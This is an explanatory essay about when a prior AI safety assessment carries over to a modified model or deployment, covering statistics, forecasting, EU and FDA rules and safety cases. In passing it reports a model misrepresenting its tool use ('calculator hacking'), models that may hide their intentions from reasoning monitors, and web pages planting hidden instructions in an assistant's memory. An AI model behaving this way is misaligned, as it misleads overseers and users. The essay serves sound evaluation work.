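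The two checkpoints completed nine of the 20 attempts between them. If they were equally capable and chance alone decided which attempts succeeded, the split would be at least as uneven as three and six about 37% of the time (Fisher's exact test, *p* = 0.37). Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant only if *p* is below 0.05, so this difference isn't significant.

That doesn't show that the checkpoints are equally good. If the true success rate had doubled from 30% to 60%, a comparison with ten runs of each checkpoint would find a significant difference only about one time in eight. For an 80% chance of finding it, AISI would need about 42 runs of each. The 95% range for the change in the success rate runs from a fall of about 12 percentage points to a rise of about 60.

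AISI had other evidence that the newer checkpoint was stronger. The newer checkpoint completed a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, while the earlier one had never completed it. Those successes show that the model can complete the network, and that claim doesn't need a significance test. Anyone who had generalized the April failure to Mythos Preview as a whole would have been wrong within weeks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* also distinguishes an early internal checkpoint from a much stronger April version, though these may not be the two that AISI tested.

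### Testing for equivalence

To show that two versions are about equally good, an evaluator needs an equivalence test, which starts from the assumption that they differ by at least some margin. The evaluator then has to show that the difference is smaller. In an ordinary test, the evaluator starts from the assumption that there is no difference and looks for evidence of one.

The standard method uses two one-sided tests. For a margin of 2 percentage points, one test must rule out that the new version is at least 2 points worse, and the other that it is at least 2 points better. In practice, the evaluator calculates a 90% confidence interval for the difference and checks that the whole interval lies between −2 and +2 points.

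*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) examines 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original. None came with a margin stated in advance or with the answers to individual questions that a reader would need to check the claim. Singh considers the claims unsupported by the evidence published with them, but doesn't call any of them false.

Singh also gave 1,000 mathematics problems to two 4-bit copies of one model, compressed by different methods, and repeated this with five samples of the data used for compression. Their average scores were 74.3% and 73.7%. Yet on 9.1% of the problems only the first copy was right, and on 8.5% only the second was. Disagreements like these add uncertainty to the comparison even when they nearly cancel out. If *d* is the share of questions on which exactly one version is right, and *m* is the margin, Singh's formula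 for the number of questions needed is:

*n* = 6.18 × *d* / *m*²

With *d* = 17.66% and a margin of 2 points, that comes to 2,730 questions, nearly three times as many as Singh used. Halving the margin would quadruple the number.

The formula may underestimate the number of questions needed for a full equivalence test. If the two versions are truly equal, it gives each of the one-sided tests an 80% chance of passing, but both must pass, and the chance of that is only about 60%. Raising it to 80% would take nearly 40% more questions, or about 3,800.

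A safety assessor usually cares only whether the new version is worse, so one of the two tests is enough and the formula applies unchanged. For example, the hypothetical assessor could test the assistant on the same requests with system prompts 14 and 19. If the verdicts differ on 2% of requests, and the company can accept an increase of less than 1 percentage point in the failure rate, the assessor needs about 1,240 requests. With the 300 requests from March, the smallest margin the assessor could reasonably plan for is about 2 percentage points.

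The choice of margin can decide the result, so the assessor should set it before seeing the data. *PRISM* (2026), which reports experiments on altering models' internal activity, adopted a margin of 7 points at a reviewer's suggestion after the main results were known. All five intervals fell within it. The paper rightly calls this exploratory, because anyone who already knows the results can find a margin wide enough to include them. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) avoids the problem by reporting the narrowest margin its data support, so readers can compare it with their own.

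A margin also has to suit the decision. *NOLLI* (2026) compared 12 models on puzzles in English and Korean. Four did significantly better in one language, but by less than 5 points. The researchers had set a margin of 10 points, so they counted the results as equivalent. That margin is reasonable for puzzle scores, but for the assistant it would allow a failure rate of 1% to rise to almost 11%.

Both versions also need the same scoring method. Singh changed only the rule that extracts the final answer from a model's reply, and the measured accuracy on the same replies rose from 23.2% to 56.6%.

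### Making a forecast before the test

An assessor who believes that a result carries over should be able to predict what a test of the new version will find. Writing down the prediction before running the test makes it harder to explain away a surprising result.

Chan proposes formalising this as a prediction evaluation. Suppose a developer asks a regulator to approve a model and submits its test results. The regulator prepares a different set of tests and describes them to the developer, who must predict, without running them, whether the model will pass each one. The regulator then runs the tests and scores the predictions. If the developer does little better than chance, it probably doesn't understand how its results generalise, and the regulator might ask for more testing, require closer monitoring or block the release. The new tests could also give the model different tools, so that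 the exercise measures how well the developer predicts the behaviour of a variant.

If a model fails 95% of the tests, somebody who always predicts failure will be right 95% of the time without understanding the model. Chan therefore suggests comparing the developer's score with the scores of people who know only basic facts about the model, such as its size. A regulator might also want to penalise underestimates of a dangerous capability more heavily than overestimates, but forecasters could then exaggerate every capability to avoid the penalty. Chan suggests that judging their reasoning as well as their answers might prevent this.

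Chan also asks whether running more tests would be simpler. It probably would be for a single variant. Forecasts are more useful when there are too many variants to test, because an assessor can forecast the results for all of them, test a few chosen at random, and use the errors on those few to judge how far to trust the other forecasts.

A few tests of the new version can also make forecasts much more accurate. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicted new models' benchmark scores from older models' results and a few of the new model's own scores. For eight models released between DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4.1, the median error was between 6 and 12 points with one known score and less than 4 points with ten. These are medians on capability benchmarks, so they don't show how large the errors can get or whether the method would work for safety.

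### OpenAI's forecast for GPT-5.4

The most thorough test of such forecasts so far comes from OpenAI. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed the last reply from each and had the new model write it instead. An automated grader then counted how often the new replies showed each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. This method uses realistic requests in realistic proportions and gives the model fewer signs that it is being tested.

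The researchers registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 before its release. They later improved their method and registered new forecasts before looking at how the model had behaved in use. The table shows four of the results as rates per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 24.9 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.8 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
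| Extremism | 0.8 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |

Across three releases, the method correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases where the rate of a type of disallowed content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that caused trouble in the past, were right in seven of the 13.

It was worse at predicting the rates themselves. The main registered hypothesis was that the forecasts would beat the assumption that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2. The forecasts did better for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but not on average (*p* = 0.66). They tended to do better where the rate had changed a lot and worse where it had hardly changed. Williams and colleagues also found errors in their analysis after seeing the outcomes, and correcting these made their method look worse. They report the results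 from every stage, which makes the study more credible.

The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator but acts as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, 21 times as high. To find the cause, the researchers had GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in its own conversations as well as in GPT-5.2's. The largest errors came mostly from differences between the simulation and the real service, such as how tools responded, and less from changes in what users asked. With a perfect copy of the real service, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

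This is encouraging for an ordinary new version of a chat model, but much less so for the hypothetical assistant. Its old conversations don't include a browser, so there is nothing realistic to replay. Williams and colleagues warn that their results don't show that the method works when a model's abilities change suddenly.

### Forecasting rare failures

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used only a few hundred or a thousand requests to try to predict the rare failures that a small test misses. Most of the researchers were from Anthropic, and they studied its Claude models.

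Because a model's replies to the same request vary, Jones and colleagues estimated each request's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces a harmful reply. Most of the danger comes from the few requests with the highest probabilities. The researchers looked at how the highest probability grows with the number of requests, then extended the trend to larger numbers.

For example, suppose the worst request in 100 has a 0.01% chance of producing a harmful reply, and the worst in 1,000 has a 0.1% chance. The method assumes that the logarithm of the probability is multiplied by a constant factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. Here the logarithms to base 10 are −4 and −3, so the factor is 0.75. The next two logarithms are −2.25 and −1.69, which give a 0.6% chance for the worst request in 10,000 and a 2% chance for the worst in 100,000. The actual method fits the trend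 to the ten highest probabilities in the test.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. That is impressive for such a long extrapolation, but a factor of ten is a large error if the decision is close.

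Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the researchers sampled complete replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key word. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst request would have more than a 50% chance of producing a harmful reply.

Jones and colleagues used the same model for the small test and the large one in each forecast, and drew both sets of requests from the same source. They did not try to carry a forecast from one model to another. The closest they came to testing variants was an experiment with 100,000 different system prompts, in which they predicted how strongly the worst prompt would push Claude 3.5 Sonnet towards choices such as seeking power. The method worked fairly well there too, but one model had written all the prompts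 to the same pattern. The researchers say they studied only an increase in the number of requests, not a change in the kind of request.

Pernice and Aranguri came closer to using one variant to predict another. They blended each next-token prediction from Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, with that of a copy that had lost most of its tendency to refuse. Blends weighted towards the altered copy gave harmful replies often enough to measure. They then extended the trend to the original model, where such replies were too rare to count easily. For requests that the original had refused 100 times in a row, this extrapolation identified which ones it would eventually answer, using up to 30 times fewer samples than testing the original directly.

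Pernice and Aranguri compared the method with importance sampling, another kind of reweighting, which takes harmful replies from the altered copy and weights each one by how much more or less likely the original is to write it than the copy. Both methods have to run the original model to get its probabilities, so they reduce the computation needed to test it but can't replace the test. They also note that the trend they relied on may not hold for other models.

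### What monitoring can confirm

After release, the company can compare its forecasts with what happens in real use. Monitoring measures common failures well and can reveal some that nobody thought to test for.

This method can miss rare problems unless somebody checks enough replies. Williams and colleagues looked for new kinds of misbehaviour in about 700,000 replies from GPT-5.4 and found none. They had calculated in advance that they could reliably detect any problem that occurred in at least 0.003% of replies, if their reviewers recognised every problem that appeared ten times or more. In a service that gives a million replies a day, a problem just below that threshold could still occur almost 30 times a day. A catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations would have about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million.

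Monitoring also covers only what the company can see. Williams and colleagues left out business customers, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so their rates may not apply to those. Their automated grader looked for deception by reading the model's written reasoning, a method that will stop working if future models hide their intentions better. For the hypothetical assistant, the company can count replies that would help with a break-in, but it may never learn whether a user carried one out.

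A change in the measured rate doesn't always have an obvious cause. In OpenAI's data, misbehaviour rates often varied more during the life of one model than between that model and the next. Some of that variation may have come from updates to the system prompt, so the company needs a dated record of every configuration to interpret changes in the rate.

Releasing a new version in stages can limit the harm from a wrong forecast. *Tutorial on Flow-Based Network Traffic Classification Using Machine Learning* (2026) describes two common ways to do this. In a shadow deployment, the new version receives real requests but its outputs don't affect anything. In a canary deployment, it serves a small share of users, and the share grows if the results are good.

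Shadow deployment suits a chat system better than one with a browser. A browsing assistant's clicks determine what it sees next, so the company can't observe a whole task without letting it act on real websites. OpenAI has tried using a second model to simulate tool responses. In a test on its employees' coding tasks, a model asked to pick the real record from a pair chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, which is close to chance. But the simulation drew on the original code and many past tool responses, and the assistant's company doesn't yet have such records for its browser.

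The company could instead give the browser to 1% of its users for a month. If it checked 1,000 typical sessions and found no failures, it could put an upper bound of about 0.3% on the failure rate for sessions like those. Skilled attackers might not be among the first users, though, or might wait to attack until everyone has the browser.

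## Deciding whether to rely on the old assessment or test again

The assessor now has a list of differences, some experimental evidence and a few calculations, but somebody still has to decide whether the company may rely on the March result. Laws, voluntary codes and company policies now set terms for this kind of decision, and the European Union's terms are the most detailed.

### The EU's test for a similar model

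The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models, which it calls models with systemic risk. It presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet these duties. The Commission has confirmed that the code is an adequate way to show compliance, and Anthropic has signed it, according to Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models*.

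The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* normally requires a provider to have independent evaluators test its model, give outside evaluators access after release, and send the EU's AI Office an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months. The provider can skip these steps for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a *safe reference model*. It makes the comparison separately for each risk, and can skip the six-monthly report only if the model meets this standard for every one.

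A model can serve as the reference if it meets three conditions:

- The provider put it on the market before the chapter came out, or completed a full risk assessment, found the risk acceptable and sent the AI Office its report.
- The provider knows enough about its design, capabilities, propensities and safeguards.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to think its risk is unacceptable.

The new model then has to meet three more:

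- The provider foresees no materially different way for it to cause the harm.
- It scores no higher than the reference on quick benchmarks of general ability and of the abilities relevant to the risk. The provider may disregard a negligible margin of error, and minor gains that don't materially add to the risk.
- The provider knows of no difference in capabilities, propensities or safeguards that could foreseeably make the risk materially greater, and has no other reason to think it is greater.

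This resembles the bounding argument, but the provider compares the new model with one whose risk it has already accepted rather than with a danger threshold. A new flagship model will usually score higher than all earlier models, so the exemption mainly helps smaller and cheaper variants.

The test is stricter about capability, which the provider has to measure, than about propensities and safeguards, where the provider only has to know of no relevant differences. A provider that has measured little will know of few differences. The chapter partly guards against this by requiring a wider safety margin where information is missing, but it gives no figure for a "negligible" margin of error. A benchmark with few questions has a large margin of error, so almost any two models could look alike on it unless the provider runs an equivalence test with a margin set in advance.

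A reference can also lose its status, for example after an incident. The provider then has six months to find another reference or complete the steps it skipped. The appendix doesn't require the provider to withdraw the dependent model in the meantime, although the general duty to proceed only if the risk is acceptable still applies. The appendix also doesn't specify whether a model that used the exemption can become the reference for the next one, which could create a chain of comparisons.

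Providers may also overlook variants they offer to only a few customers. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that evaluations have largely focused on the standard public release, and trusted-access programmes get less consistent attention. These programmes often give approved users a version with fewer safeguards, so a result for the public version may not apply to it.

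### When a change requires a new report

Under the Code, a provider must update its report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for accepting the risk. The European Commission's chapter gives examples:

- a condition that the provider had named in advance has come about;
- the model's capabilities, propensities or opportunities to act have changed materially, for instance through further training, more tools or more computing power in use;
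- people are using it differently or have built it into other systems;
- it or a similar model has been involved in a serious incident or a near miss;
- new findings suggest that the earlier assessment was materially inaccurate.

If the provider makes such a change deliberately, it has to finish the update and a full risk assessment before releasing the changed model. The Code allows the provider to reuse parts of the old assessment that are still appropriate, but it has to include them in the new assessment and give reasons for reusing them.

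The first example depends on a requirement that the provider list, in its original report, the foreseeable conditions under which its case for accepting the risk would no longer hold. These conditions are retest triggers, and listing them early makes it harder to explain away a change later. If the assistant's company had made such a list in March, it could have included "any tool that lets the assistant act on other computers", which would have settled the current dispute about the browser.

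Between full assessments, the provider runs lighter tests at points it chooses, such as after a certain amount of training or when more users get access. The chapter suggests at least 20 business days for most full evaluations. A provider that made a material change every month would be testing almost all the time, so it has a strong incentive to call its changes immaterial.

The Commission has been able to check such judgements since 2 August 2026, when it gained powers to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests three weeks later. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

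These powers may not cover the most important choices. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that providers still partly decide for themselves what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and don't have to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them. Whether a change is "material" is the same kind of choice, and all the later steps depend on it.

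The AI Office has tightened its reading of marginal-risk clauses, which allow a model to be accepted because it adds little to the danger from models already available. The German article *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* reports that the Office told signatories at a July 2026 meeting that they may use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with strict evidence. Low marginal risk is a much weaker reason to accept a model than similarity to a safe model, because the existing models may themselves be dangerous.

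### Who is responsible for a modified model

Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) treat a model as legally the same model for its whole life, even if its provider trains it further or compresses it, and the provider has to keep assessing it. This legal status determines who is responsible and which report to update, but it doesn't make an old test result valid for the new weights.

A different company that modifies the model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The rough test in the guidelines is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the company can't find out or estimate how much computing power the original took, and the original is a model with systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations, or about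 3.3 × 10²⁴.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the threshold is high so that most companies can fine-tune models without taking on a provider's duties. The guidelines aren't legally binding, and each case needs its own assessment. Even a company above the threshold generally has to document only what it changed.

That may be a sensible way to spare small companies paperwork, but it is a poor guide to whether a test result still applies to a changed model. Fine-tuning can greatly improve a model, or make it give harmful answers on subjects unrelated to the fine-tuning data, while staying far below the threshold. Giving a model a browser also falls below the threshold, because it requires no training.

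The assistant's company rents its model and doesn't change the weights, so it isn't the model's provider under these guidelines. It may be the provider of an AI system, a role with separate obligations. The model's provider is supposed to consider foreseeable tools and software when it assesses the model, but it can't have tested this assistant with its browser and system prompt. If the company doesn't test that combination, nobody else is likely to.

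### California's law and the developers' own triggers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The report has to summarise their assessment of catastrophic risks. The law doesn't define a substantial modification, but it requires each developer to explain in its published safety framework how it decides that a model has changed enough to need a new report. Outsiders can then criticise the rule and check whether the developer followed it, but two developers may treat the same change differently.

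Early versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework based the decision to retest on *effective compute*, the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in training methods.

| Policy | What prompts a new assessment or report |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | A fourfold increase in effective compute, or six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation |
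| Anthropic, February 2026 (version 3.0) | Risk Reports every three to six months |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | Any increase in effective compute of more than a factor of two, or a major algorithmic breakthrough |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A new frontier model, an agent that substantially advances capability, an update with unexpectedly large gains, or a change in deployment that makes the existing reports no longer reasonably applicable |

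Triggers based on computing power or time are easy to check and hard to dispute. But a trigger based on training would have missed the change of harness that raised GPT-6 Astra's scores so much. A time limit catches changes that nobody noticed, but the interval doesn't depend on how much the system has changed.

OpenAI's 2025 wording comes closest to the assessor's question because it depends on whether the old reports still apply. Its examples of changes in deployment include allowing customers to fine-tune the model, publishing the weights and adding significant new features. The drawback is that the same company makes the change, judges its importance and pays for the tests. It would be safer to judge each change and also set a fixed date by which somebody tests again regardless.

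### Medical devices approved by similarity

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has decades of experience with approval by similarity. Makers of moderate-risk devices usually apply for 510(k) clearance, which requires them to show that a new device is substantially equivalent to a *predicate*, a device already legally on the market. The two must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the difference must not raise new kinds of safety questions, and the evidence must show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. The FDA also applied this standard to the Therac-25.

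A device cleared this way can serve as the predicate for the next, so small differences can build up over a long chain even though each device closely resembles the one before it. The best-known example is the DePuy ASR XL, an all-metal hip implant that the FDA cleared without requiring a clinical trial. DePuy recalled it in 2010 after many of the implants failed early. In a 2013 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg traced its predicates back more than five decades.

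The implant's history shows that a series of reasonable comparisons can end with a product that nobody has properly tested. One case can't establish how often this happens, and many devices with long chains of predecessors work well. When a manufacturer changes its own device, the FDA expects it to compare the new version with the version the agency last cleared, not just with the latest revision. This limits drift within one product but not from one product to the next. The EU's similarity test would have the same weakness if each exempted model could become the reference for its successor.

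The most useful part of the FDA's approach for AI is comparing intended uses. A chat assistant and an assistant that acts on websites for three hours have different intended uses, so the comparison would probably end there, whatever their benchmark scores. The approach works less well for general-purpose models, because they have no single intended use. Also, nobody can examine two sets of model weights and see which differences affect safety, whereas engineers can measure a hip implant's size and materials and have some idea how each affects wear.

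### Changes approved in advance

Since December 2022, American law has also let the FDA approve future changes along with the device. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it intends to make, the tests each change must pass and the risks involved. Once the plan is approved, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

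Planning changes and setting the test criteria in advance suits software that gets frequent updates. For example, the maker of a program that finds tumours in scans could plan to retrain it on new images and set the minimum accuracy that every new version must reach. The test measures how well the program does its job, and doctors can establish the right answers.

The assistant's company could write a similar plan for edits to the system prompt, but a plan for a new model wouldn't be sensible because it would have to specify the right tests before anyone knows what the model can do. The FDA also reviews a manufacturer's plan, whereas a company that approves its own plan can set easy tests. The EU Code similarly requires providers to describe how they intend to develop a model over the next six months, but the description doesn't allow them to skip an assessment.

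### How a change affects a safety case

The rules above mostly determine when someone must reassess a system. A safety case, the structured argument introduced earlier, can help show which parts of the assessment to revisit. Lee and colleagues describe a common structure made up of claims, evidence, and arguments for why the evidence supports the claims. A main claim rests on several supporting claims, so an assessor can trace a change to the claims it affects.

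Suppose the main claim in March was that the chat assistant gives ordinary users no meaningful help in breaking into computers. The table shows four supporting claims and how the new features affect each one.

| Supporting claim | Evidence from March | With browser, memory and long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| It rarely helps when users ask outright | No failures in 300 requests | May still be true, but the evidence comes from another configuration |
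| It can't act on other computers | Code check found no tools | False |
| The filter checks everything it produces | Sample requests, text replies only | False for actions in the browser |
| The model is the one that testers examined | Provider's word | Features make no difference, but the promise is six months old |

A change may make a claim false, or leave it possibly true but without adequate evidence. The second and third claims are now false, so more testing can't support them, and the company has to change the design or find a different argument. For the first claim, new evidence may be enough.

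The main claim needs all four supporting claims, so it fails if any one of them is lost. The evidence for the others may still be useful in a new safety case. The assessor also has to recheck the reasoning that connects the claims, because the company could repair each one separately and still miss the danger that the assistant reads a hidden instruction on a web page and stores it in memory.

Srivastava's rule for invalidating evidence in proportion to a change works in much the same way. To guard against wishful thinking, his method also requires assessors never to treat an unresolved claim as safe, and to count a safeguard only if tests have shown that it works under realistic failures.

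Lee and colleagues point out that a traditional safety case stays largely settled until the next design change, because engineers can hold the approved design fixed. The owner of an application built on a rented AI model can't hold the model fixed if the provider may update it without notice. Lee and colleagues would therefore link the safety case's claims to live measurements and update the case when the results change, at least for failures common enough to measure.

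### The assurance engineers' criticism

Some specialists in safety engineering think AI developers use the term "safety case" but leave out most of the method. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the formal use of safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. Engineers in such industries begin a safety case when they start designing a system and maintain the case until they retire the system, but AI researchers have mostly written theirs to justify releasing a model that already exists.

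An argument written that late has to rely mainly on testers' failure to find dangerous behaviour. Feakins and colleagues compare this with aviation, where an aircraft is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, not just because test aircraft didn't crash. They also criticise one published framework for presenting evidence that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks without arguing why that evidence is enough. A badly done safety case only confirms a decision somebody has already made, which engineers call "paper safety".

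The criticism matters a great deal for untested variants, because reasons based on design can cover variants that no test has reached. If a company uses software that the model can't alter to block its assistant from submitting forms, that protection should hold for every later system prompt. If the company instead tests the assistant and sees no harmful form submissions, the result covers only the prompts and pages tested.

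One reply is that developers can't design a language model the way engineers design an engine, and discover many of its abilities only after training, so the safety argument has to rely more on late tests. Feakins and colleagues accept that AI is new but don't think this excuses the omission. Developers still choose the training data and decide whether to adopt a design that makes a model's reasoning harder to read, and they could assess those choices before training begins.

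AI researchers could also reply that their work does not entirely ignore development. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that several earlier papers mention it, and that one allows for extending its framework to training decisions, but they find little detail in these papers.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks safety cases encourage bad reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues respond that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development. That is a good answer to the charge that safety cases replace evidence, but the temptation to argue towards a release remains whatever form the document takes, so somebody with no stake in the release should review it.

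The hypothetical company has no access to the history of its rented model, so it can't write a full traditional safety case. But it controls the browser, memory, permissions and filter, which it hasn't released yet. The engineers' advice is easy to follow for these parts and probably cheaper than more testing.

### The costs of retesting and of getting it wrong

Srivastava breaks down the expected loss from each use of a system into three factors:

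chance of a failure × chance that the failure causes harm × average size of the harm

The assessor can use this to compare the cost of a full assessment with the cost of wrongly relying on the old one. Suppose that in 20,000 sessions a year, users ask the new assistant for help with a break-in. If the old conclusion is wrong, the assistant helps in 1% of these sessions, or 200. If one in ten of those leads to a real break-in, there are 20 break-ins a year. At an average loss of $400,000 each, they cost $8 million.

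Suppose also that there is a 10% chance that the old conclusion is wrong, and that a full assessment would discover this 80% of the time. The assessment then prevents an expected loss of:

0.10 × 0.80 × $8 million = $640,000

If a new assessment costs $500,000, including the delay to the launch, it is worth doing when the chance that the old conclusion is wrong is above about 8%. At 5%, it prevents an expected loss of $320,000, which is less than it costs. These numbers are invented, but a real calculation would also depend on how likely the old conclusion is to be wrong, which the assessor doesn't know.

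The case for small tests is much stronger. A bridging test is a limited new test that checks whether one old result still holds. If it costs $10,000 and would detect the error only 30% of the time, it is worth running if the chance of error exceeds about 0.4%. Running the model may be a small part of the cost of even a large assessment. AISI paid a median of $168 per attempt when it tested GPT-6.2 Astra on its simulated network, so 200 attempts at that price would cost about $33,600. Staff time and delay will often cost more.

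Delay can also cause harm. If an update corrects a known weakness, users keep the worse version until the assessment ends. In that case, the company might release the correction after a short test and hold back any new features until they have had a full one.

The calculation leaves out some reasons for caution. Most of the loss from a break-in falls on the victims, so a company that counts only its own costs will test too little. An average also doesn't distinguish many small losses from one disaster. Srivastava limits the formula to harms that people can measure on a suitable scale, and would not let a business benefit outweigh an absolute prohibition. For example, if the company has decided that its assistant must never attack a hospital, the assessor shouldn't enter a price for such an attack.

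### The decision on the assistant

The March report is still a valid record of what testers found, but the company can't rely on it to justify releasing the new assistant. The table lists the assessor's decision for each claim.

| Claim | Decision | What the assessor needs |
|---|---|---|
| The new logo has no effect on the assistant's replies | Carry over | The code check already done |
| The reviewers' rules identify harmful text replies | Carry over, for text only | Separate rules for judging the assistant's actions |
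| The old chat version still rarely helps when users ask outright | Bridging test | New requests to the current model, with the old prompt and harness |
| The new assistant rarely helps when users ask outright and it answers in text | Bridging test | The same requests, with the new prompt, memory and harness |
| Users can't get more help by splitting a request or continuing a conversation | Full assessment, even if the company cancels the new features | Conversations of 50 messages, with skilled testers |
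| The assistant won't break into computers itself | Full assessment | Three-hour tasks on practice networks |
| The filter stops harmful actions in the browser | Redesign, then full assessment | A filter that checks actions, and attempts to get round it |
| Web pages can't plant lasting instructions in memory | Full assessment | Pages with hidden text, followed by new conversations |

If the company only needs to know that the failure rate is below 1%, the bridging tests don't have to compare the new results with those from March. A fresh set of 300 requests with no failures would show this with 95% confidence, whereas showing that the rate has risen by less than 1 percentage point would take about 1,240 requests, on the assumptions used earlier. However, a system with a true failure rate of 0.1% would fail the 300-request test about a quarter of the time. With 473 requests, the assessor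 can allow one failure at the same confidence level, and that system would pass about 92% of the time.

The full assessment should begin by testing the whole assistant with its filter off and three hours allowed for each task. If the result is far enough below the company's danger threshold, it would also cover the smaller versions' capabilities by the bounding argument, but not their behaviour. If the result is not far enough below the threshold, the company has to rely on its safeguards and test them in each version.

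If the product team doesn't want to wait, it could first release a restricted version with no memory, a ten-minute limit and a browser that can only read pages from an approved list. Software outside the model would have to enforce these limits. This version is also a variant and needs its own tests, but far fewer, because it can't send commands to other people's computers.

Whoever approves a release should sign the decision and give it an expiry date, perhaps six months away. The approval should end early if any of the following happens:

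- the provider announces a new model, or a regular rerun of the tests suggests that the model has changed;
- the product team adds a tool or permission, or lets tasks run longer;
- anybody changes the filter or what it checks;
- this assistant or a similar one is involved in an incident or a near miss.

The company edits the system prompt too often to run a full assessment each time. It can approve minor edits in advance, provided every new prompt passes the 473-request test and a short set of browser tasks. An edit that gives the assistant more freedom to act, such as an instruction to finish tasks without asking, doesn't count as minor. The pass mark stays the same after each edit, so ten small deteriorations are unlikely to push the failure rate far above 1% without a prompt failing the test.
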